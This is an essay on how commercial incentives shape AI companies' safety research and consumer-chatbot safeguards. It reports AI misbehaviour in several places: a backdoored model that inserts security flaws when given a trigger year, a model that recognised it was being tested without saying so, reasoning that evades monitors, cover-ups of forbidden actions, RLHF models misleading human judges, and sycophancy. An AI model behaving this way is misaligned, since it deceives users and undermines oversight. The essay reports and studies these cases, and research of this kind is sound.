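### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024, on how to build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. A paper counted if the company had published it on its website or employed the first author. They found 80 papers and put each under the one research approach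 that fitted it best.

The papers fell under nine approaches. Delaney and colleagues added two more that universities and non-profits were exploring but no company paper covered. They then asked whether work on each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Approach | Papers | Main commercial considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 | Makes chatbots much more helpful and less offensive |
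| Interpretability: working out how a model reaches its answers | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help in designing models |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour in unusual situations or under attack | 10 | Opens up uses where mistakes are expensive |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Regulators increasingly ask for them |
| Power-seeking: whether models try to gain resources or influence | 3 | Limits on it may make AI agents less useful |
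| Honesty: models that report what they have learned accurately | 3 | Makes answers more dependable |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees | 2 | Distant payoff, and the first versions may be less capable |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Also helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms: deliberately flawed models for experiments | 1 | Risks bad publicity, regulation and lawsuits |
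| Multi-agent safety: harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | Useful, but nobody knows whom to blame for a failure |
| Control: limiting the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | Could let a company use models it does not fully trust |

The first four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. This fits Dai's complaint that companies favour alignment problems whose solution improves a product. Human feedback is the clearest case, since RLHF began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots far more useful. But Delaney and colleagues judged companies' motives in the same report in which they counted the papers, so the match between motives and counts is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

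The human feedback category also contains some speculative work, such as "debate", in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Researchers hope this will let people supervise work that is too difficult for them to check alone. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods closest to practical use, because these bring benefits sooner and more reliably.

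Interpretability research is harder to explain as a way to increase sales, because few customers see the results. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may matter more than any incentive all companies share. They left values out of their analysis of motives, although all three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale risks.

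Model organisms are named after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of humans. In a 2024 example, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. Commenters on Aschenbrenner's post expected companies to neglect this kind of research on hidden deception. The research carries the same legal risk as Meta's internal research on teenagers, since a court could treat it as evidence that the company knew of a danger.

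### Which forecasts held

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain neglected without money from outside the companies. They expected companies to do somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

The forecast for model organisms did not hold at OpenAI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, lists an OpenAI paper on "emergent misalignment". The researchers trained models to give bad advice on one subject, such as car maintenance, and studied why the models then misbehaved on other subjects. Anthropic also continued its work on model organisms, as Delaney and colleagues had thought it might.

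One reason to continue may be that flawed models are useful for checking whether an audit works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that turns a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into text. One language model describes the activity, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about what the original model is computing.

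The researchers tested the tool on a deliberately misaligned model, where they knew what an investigator ought to find. AI agents with the tool investigated the model more successfully than agents using other methods. Anthropic also used it to audit a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Delaney and colleagues had described testing safety methods as one purpose of model organisms, but they saw no immediate economic benefit in such research. A tool that helps a company audit its own product before release comes closer to providing that benefit.

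Companies have taken up research on control, as Delaney and colleagues expected. In 2025, OpenAI published research on using one model to check another's written reasoning for attempts to cheat. Honesty has also received more attention, including Anthropic's work on detecting lies. It is less clear whether research on power-seeking has increased, because recent investigations of misbehaving models cover many other faults too. Unlearning is also hard to judge, partly because companies can filter the training data instead. In 2025, Anthropic tested filtering out information about weapons so that a model would have less to unlearn.

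The other two forecasts of neglect have been more accurate. Research on the safety of AI agents, including how they interact, was still scarce in early 2025. On safety by design, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists 2026 work on using language models to verify software, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such proofs can make the software around a model safer, but they don't guarantee how the model will behave.

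### Companies and universities

The 80 papers are about developing safe models, so they cannot show how much companies study products already in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes harm to users and society after release. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025.

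The researchers started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, selected those with a safety-related word such as "risk", "bias" or "testing" in the title or abstract, and used a language model to remove the ones that were not really about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. They divided credit for joint work by the share of authors at each institution, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper.

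After this adjustment, safety and reliability made up about one in six of the companies' papers and one in eight of the universities'. The companies' generative AI papers were also cited more, an average of 78 times each compared with 22 for the universities'. So companies were not neglecting safety in general, at least in what they published.

However, the companies' safety research focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues estimated that even among the testing papers, only 15% to 35% dealt substantially with products in use, and the proportion was similar at universities. Most research on bias came from universities. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although these had been the main work of trust-and-safety teams at social networks.

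Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to high-risk uses and harms. These topics appeared in just 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
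| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |

Companies that had put chatbots in front of hundreds of millions of people studied only some consumer harms more than universities did. They did more research on false answers, which users notice and which make a product less valuable. They did much less on misinformation and phishing, whose victims are often not their customers. Neither the companies nor the universities had a paper on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots. A user who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day may be harmed without complaining, and may also be valuable to the company as a customer.

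The numbers are small, and the searches were crude. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search could miss one that mentioned only "patients" and "doctors". Still, the differences for false answers and misinformation fit the reputation models better than the simple claim about consumer harms. Companies have the most reason to study faults that customers both notice and dislike.

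Commercial motives explain only part of the pattern. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and fear of lawsuits, but also the influence of people who worry about human extinction and see the model itself, rather than how companies sell it, as the main source of danger. A company interested only in this year's sales would have little reason to study whether future models might seek power. Concerns about extinction and lawsuits could both draw researchers away from the everyday harms of chatbots.

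Outside researchers cannot easily fill the gap because companies hold the data. To find out whether a chatbot encourages dependence, a researcher might need months of conversations from the same people. The company has those conversations, but publishing findings from them could help someone sue it. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to the records, with users' privacy protected, and shielding participating companies from some liability. This would reduce the legal risk of studying their own products, which also discouraged carmakers and social networks from doing such research.

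Some companies have since published more about how people use their products. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a 2026 study in which nearly 81,000 users explained how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. The company has also released data for independent researchers, and its *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models during tests and in the company's own work. The survey is closer than the report to what Strauss and colleagues wanted, but asking users about their fears will not reveal much about harm to non-users.

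### The share of safety over time

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies using 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. From the titles alone, a language model estimated the probability that each item was about safety, about making AI more capable, or about something else. A statistical model then turned these classifications into a smooth curve for each company.

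Anthropic's share of safety publications fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. By the end of 2025, someone judging only by these publications might have ranked Anthropic and OpenAI equally, despite Anthropic's stronger reputation for safety. The companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap, so their ranking is much less certain than the decline in Anthropic's share.

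Even a clear fall in the share of safety posts does not necessarily mean that a company is doing less safety research. If a company publishes 20 safety posts every year while its other posts increase from 10 to 40, the safety share falls from 67% to 33%. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic as it began to publicise products such as its coding tool. The count also excluded Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place where many of its safety posts appear.

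Google DeepMind is even harder to compare. Its index lists ordinary research papers, while the other two companies select fewer items for their main blogs. DeepMind also does a lot of scientific work, in biology for example, that it can publish without helping its competitors. Each scientific paper lowers safety's share of its publications without reducing safety research on its chatbots.

### What the counts miss

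Companies have good reasons to keep some research private, and these reasons apply to some subjects more than others. Attackers may learn what to try next from a paper on how to resist attacks, so Delaney and colleagues thought robustness, with ten papers, was probably less neglected than it appeared. A method that makes a model both safer and more capable may be too valuable to share with rivals. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly for competitive reasons.

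Secrecy can also make a company look more devoted to safety than it is. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, 20 of them about safety. If it publishes 15 of the safety projects and 15 of the others, safety makes up half of its publications but only a fifth of its work. Most research on making frontier models more capable stays private, so this is a serious problem for any estimate based on the share of publications about safety.

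Other work is public but not published as papers. The *Shallow review* notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the long documents that accompany new models, which Strauss and colleagues excluded. Searches can also miss relevant work. Google DeepMind had developed "Melting Pot", a set of tests for how AI systems cooperate and compete, but Delaney and colleagues' count of zero for multi-agent safety is too low because they missed relevant work of this kind, partly because the titles did not contain their search terms.

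Counting papers also gives a short note the same weight as two years' work by a large team. Splitting credit for a paper among its authors' employers does not solve this, because each paper still counts as one in total. Money and computing power would be better measures of effort, but companies disclose little about how they divide them among research topics.

### Safetywashing

It is also hard to decide what counts as safety research. A better-trained chatbot makes fewer mistakes, which is good for safety, but a company that cared only about sales would also want that. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether popular safety tests measured anything beyond general ability.

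They combined 26 chatbot models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0% would mean they had no consistent relationship.

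Two tests that researchers commonly used for alignment correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 sets of questions. The capability tests had a similar average correlation with each other, 67.5%. A company could therefore improve its alignment scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting this kind of general progress as progress in safety.

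People who vote on chatbots prefer clever answers, so their votes reward capability. When a technology reaches consumers first, a company can easily collect millions of these votes and call the result alignment. The preference for clever answers is also a reason for caution about the 31 papers on human feedback, the largest group in the count by Delaney and colleagues. But Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench measure how much people like a model's answers, so we can learn little from their weaknesses about research on debate, which is meant for cases where people can't judge the answers unaided.

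An improvement that correlates with capability can still be valuable. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 100 out of every million conversations. The next model is more capable, which lowers the number to 60, and new safety research lowers it to 50. Users benefit from both improvements, but the research accounts for only 10 of the 50 cases avoided. A test that counts all 50 as safety progress makes the research look five times as effective as it was. More capable models may also be more dangerous when people use them to cause harm, which a test of helpful answers would not detect.

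### Shorter horizons in interpretability

Interpretability was the second-largest category in the 2024 count and one of the least obviously commercial. Anthropic's interpretability team had hoped to break neural networks into parts and explain completely how those parts produce a model's behaviour. In December, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic research on how models think.

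Lindsey gives three main reasons. First, Anthropic needs to understand misbehaviour in the models it is training and selling now. Second, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss problems. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Third, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

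The technical results also supported the change. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model fully, but have made faster progress on tools that translate its internal activity into words. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main protection.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards practical problems on which it can measure progress.

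Commercial pressure may have shortened both teams' horizons. A monitor that catches misbehaviour makes a model easier to sell, and long-term research competes with products for staff and computing power. But researchers with no interest in sales might have made the same choice if they expected much more powerful models within a few years, because a complete theory that took ten years would arrive too late. They might also have concluded that the old approach was not working. Each of these motives would lead to more work on monitors and less on complete explanations, so the announcements are not enough to tell them apart.

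Whatever the motive, the companies now do less of the research that would take longest to produce useful results. Universities could take over some of it, since interpretability researchers can often learn from models much smaller than the best commercial ones. Universities would need money from governments or charities, and Delaney and colleagues counted publications to find research gaps that such money could fill.

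## Consumer chatbots: the safety practices that mass use produced

Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because people usually recognise what they want when they see it but often cannot describe it precisely enough for a machine to pursue. This safety technique also turned out to help sell chatbots.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), working at OpenAI and DeepMind, tested this idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot started by moving at random, while a person watched pairs of clips a second or two long and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A separate program learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised the movements that program scored highly. It learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. In another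 trial, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. GPT-3 had learned to continue a piece of text, so it might respond to a question with a list of similar questions. They turned it into InstructGPT, a model that tried to answer, in four steps:

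1. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons between pairs.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted the rankings.
4. The first model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

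In the third step, if two answers have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

The fourth step also needs a penalty, because the reward model only approximates what people like. Training on the score alone would produce odd answers that score well but read badly, much as the robot learned a trick with the camera. OpenAI therefore subtracted β × ln(*p*_new/*p*_old) from each answer's score, where *p*_old and *p*_new are the answer's probability before and after this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely, it loses 0.3 points.

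Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks that supplied all the necessary facts, such as summarising a document, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers in January 2022. Ten months later it released ChatGPT, which it had trained on conversations in much the same way.

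Customers got a more useful product, but the benefits to other people were less clear. While training InstructGPT, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The model was better than GPT-3 at doing what users wanted, producing less toxic text when asked to be respectful and considerably more when asked to be toxic.

### The alignment tax

Alignment training can make a model less capable at some tasks, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and French translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the final step of training.

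RLHF may not make larger models less capable, and may even improve them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that RLHF made small models worse at standard tests but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better at many of them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards. A company that cares only about sales will adopt a safety method that pleases customers and does so little harm to performance, so the use of RLHF is weak evidence about what companies would do if safety made a product worse.

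RLHF made GPT-4's confidence much less reliable, which the exam scores do not measure. Before RLHF the model was well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 70% chance of being right, it was right about 70% of the time. Customers could easily see that the model had become more helpful, but not that its calibration had worsened.

Safety researchers still disagree about whether RLHF did more for safety or for business. Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought researchers had to get a simple method working before trying more ambitious ones, such as the debates between models described earlier. He also thought RLHF had sped up commercial AI only a little, because companies could have made chatbots useful by other means, mainly by training them to imitate good answers. He argued that holding the method back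 would have hidden how capable the models already were and made later progress more abrupt.

Critics answered that ChatGPT had set off a race. Two months after its release, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, and Google hurried out its own chatbot. We can't observe what would have happened without RLHF, so estimating how much it contributed to the race is a matter of judgement. Customers liked the results of RLHF much better, which makes Christiano's claim that it had little commercial effect harder to accept than his claim that it was a necessary first step.

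Experimental evidence also suggests that RLHF can teach a model to seem right when it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to difficult reading questions and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF did not make the model's work correct more often, but people approved of it more often and accepted substantially more of the wrong answers.

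### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, the pursuit of users' approval went wrong when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea, and that users said it supported even delusions and destructive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

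A second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the company's account of the cause. In the last stage of training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

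A small change in how the signals are weighted can change which answer scores higher. Suppose someone shows the model a poor business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' clicks gives the candid answer 4 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on users' clicks | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

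Training then makes flattery more likely in every conversation of this kind.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version, as one would expect when a model flatters people. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

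The main problem was unused research rather than ignorance. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. OpenAI itself employed researchers who worked on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

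OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was out. It began the release on a Thursday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday. In the reputation models, a company has a strong incentive to behave well when problems are discovered this soon, and here the incentive did work after release. But the same users' approval had trained the fault into the model. Their clicks recorded what pleased them at the time, while the complaints came from people who had thought about what the model was doing, and someone whose delusion it had endorsed was unlikely to complain.

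OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy and deception as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to its expert testers and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry and that fully solving it would require bigger changes to how developers train models.

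Customers do not always want the problem solved. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI also learned from the episode how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. Testing before release would probably not have revealed this, so in this case mass use produced knowledge about a hazard, consistent with the shaping claim.

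### Young users

Teenagers are poorly placed to pressure a company to make its product safer. Many use free accounts, those at greatest risk may be the most attached to the product, and parents who would object often don't see the conversations. Nearly a third of American teenagers use a chatbot every day, according to a Pew survey cited in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

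The first prominent lawsuit was against Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. The company announced new protections the same day, including a message directing users to a suicide helpline and a notice after an hour of use. It must have begun work on them before the lawsuit, though Sewell had died eight months earlier. Two more families sued in Texas that December, and within days Character.AI announced a separate model for users under 18.

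In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Social networks had escaped many such cases because Section 230 covers what their users post, but Character.AI's own model had generated the messages Sewell received. The company barred minors from open-ended conversations that November. It said they made up less than a tenth of its users, so it lost relatively little business. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

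Strauss and colleagues see such lawsuits as early warnings that show researchers which harms to study. They add that companies did not always heed these warnings, citing Meta, which loosened its rules after the Character.AI cases to allow explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it.

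Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but no one had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. But it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Short tests cannot reveal this fault, and the heaviest users are the most exposed to it.

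OpenAI announced parental controls one week after the lawsuit and released them before the end of September. Parents can switch off features such as the chatbot's memory, and NBC Palm Springs reports that OpenAI also notifies them if its systems detect acute distress.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, followed on 13 October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, but not tools such as customer-service bots. Operators must have, and publish, a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must say that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 or their actual losses. This makes it easier for families to sue, because they no longer depend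 entirely on proving negligence. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

The day after California's governor signed SB 243, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful or enjoyable for many adults. He planned to relax the limits and to allow erotica for users who proved they were adults. Customers notice a refusal immediately, so their complaints often push companies towards fewer safeguards. Age checks therefore help a company commercially as well as protecting teenagers, because it can restrict teenagers without annoying adults.

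In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for under-18s to its guidelines for model behaviour (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). In August 2026, it combined its protections in a version for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that users get this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, has quiet hours, and is less likely to say it has feelings for the user. Two months later, Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

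### Violence against other people

By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits over harm to people who might never have used ChatGPT. After a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had closed the attacker's account the year before over violent conversations, but had decided against telling the police. Families of the victims sued. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out when the company contacts the police.

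*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes further limits that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Users of every age will get less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user keeps returning to the idea of seriously hurting another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

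OpenAI also said that it had referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September, and that these referrals had helped disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to charges. OpenAI cited the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer, who denies his guilt, complains that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A company that fears lawsuits over missed threats has a reason to report doubtful cases too, which can harm innocent users. The safety reports that OpenAI has promised to publish every six months from early 2027 could show how often this happens if they include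 the outcomes of referrals.

Lawsuits and news reports preceded most of these safeguards:

| Safeguard | Date | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's helpline messages and notices about time spent | October 2024 | Courts: Garcia's lawsuit, filed the same day |
| Withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Customers: complaints within days |
| Removal of Meta's rule on romantic chats with children | August 2025 | Press: questions from Reuters |
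| ChatGPT's parental controls | September 2025 | Courts: the Raine lawsuit |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats with minors | November 2025 | Courts, then regulators and the California law |
| Compulsory suicide protocols for companion chatbots | January 2026 | Law, after the first lawsuits |
| OpenAI's published policy on police referrals | April 2026 | Press: reports about the British Columbia attacker |
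| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Courts and law |
| Limits on weapons information for teenagers | October 2026 | Courts and press, then a child-safety group |

The order of events does not prove causation. A company may have planned a safeguard long before a lawsuit, and OpenAI had started suggesting breaks to users of all ages three weeks before the Raines sued. Fear of losing customers may also explain some of the haste after bad publicity. Still, most protections for minors came after a family had gone to court or a reporter had asked questions. Sycophancy, which annoyed adults, was the only problem where pressure from customers clearly came first. The California law mostly spread practices that at least one large company had already adopted under pressure, much as New York's ban on uncertified e-bikes enforced an existing standard.

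### Guessing

False answers ought to be an easier case for the market, because they harm the customer directly and companies study them more than universities do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions, to measure how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

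Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer model guessed more readily than the one it replaced.

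These figures do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. Results on an earlier version of the test, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), make it possible to work out what happened to every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7 or 8 | 42 or 43 | 13% |

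Argon gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-6 Astra, but also fewer right ones. The firm's overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, put them almost level, at 43 for GPT-6 Astra and 42 for Argon. Someone writing a pub quiz, who will check every answer, might choose the model that gets more right, but someone looking up the dose of a medicine should want the one that more often declines to answer rather than guess. Part of the difference may therefore reflect the developers' different choices about what customers want.

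Customers also find it hard to punish a wrong guess, because they usually ask questions whose answers they don't know. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers learned of the mistake only after the opposing side could not find the cases, and OpenAI paid none of the fine.

Developers have had another reason to let models guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes declines to answer. In an example OpenAI published with the paper, an older model answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly. A newer one got 22% right and only 26% wrong because it declined to answer the rest, but it would still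 rank below the older model on a test that counts only right answers.

Some rankings now penalise guessing, but mildly. In the overall index described by Artificial Analysis (2026), factual accuracy counts for 10% of the score and not guessing for 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra would have gained less than 3 points if it had guessed as rarely as Argon without losing accuracy. Even without that change, it scored 5 points higher than its predecessor.

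Guessing has become less common since *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test and reported rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for xAI's Grok 4, although the questions have since changed. Competition may still narrow the gap between companies, because in late October 2026 Google was offering its two Gemini 4 models only to selected users, so most customers could not yet choose them. But four years after ChatGPT's release, competition had not reliably removed even an error that harms the paying customer.

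### What mass use built, and where it gave no feedback

Serving hundreds of millions of people led companies to build four main kinds of protection:

- **Refusals.** Developers train models to decline some requests, and to tell a novelist's question about violence from a threat.
- **Filters.** Separate programs check what users send and what the model produces. OpenAI scans text, images and audio as people use its products, and compares images with databases of known child abuse material. In November 2026 it released a new detection tool, announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.
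- **Age checks.** Software estimates a user's age from behaviour, and an adult whom it misjudges can prove their age through an outside company.
- **Abuse monitoring.** Automated systems flag suspicious accounts, and staff decide whether to close them or contact the police.

Much of this came from the trust-and-safety teams of social networks, but training a model to refuse was new. Companies have since used these methods against dangers that no customer had complained about. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. There were no records of successful attacks to learn from, so Anthropic had language models write the training examples. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the model refuse slightly more harmless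 requests and raised the cost of running it by about 24%. Unlike RLHF, the filters had a real alignment tax, and they mainly protected people other than the customers.

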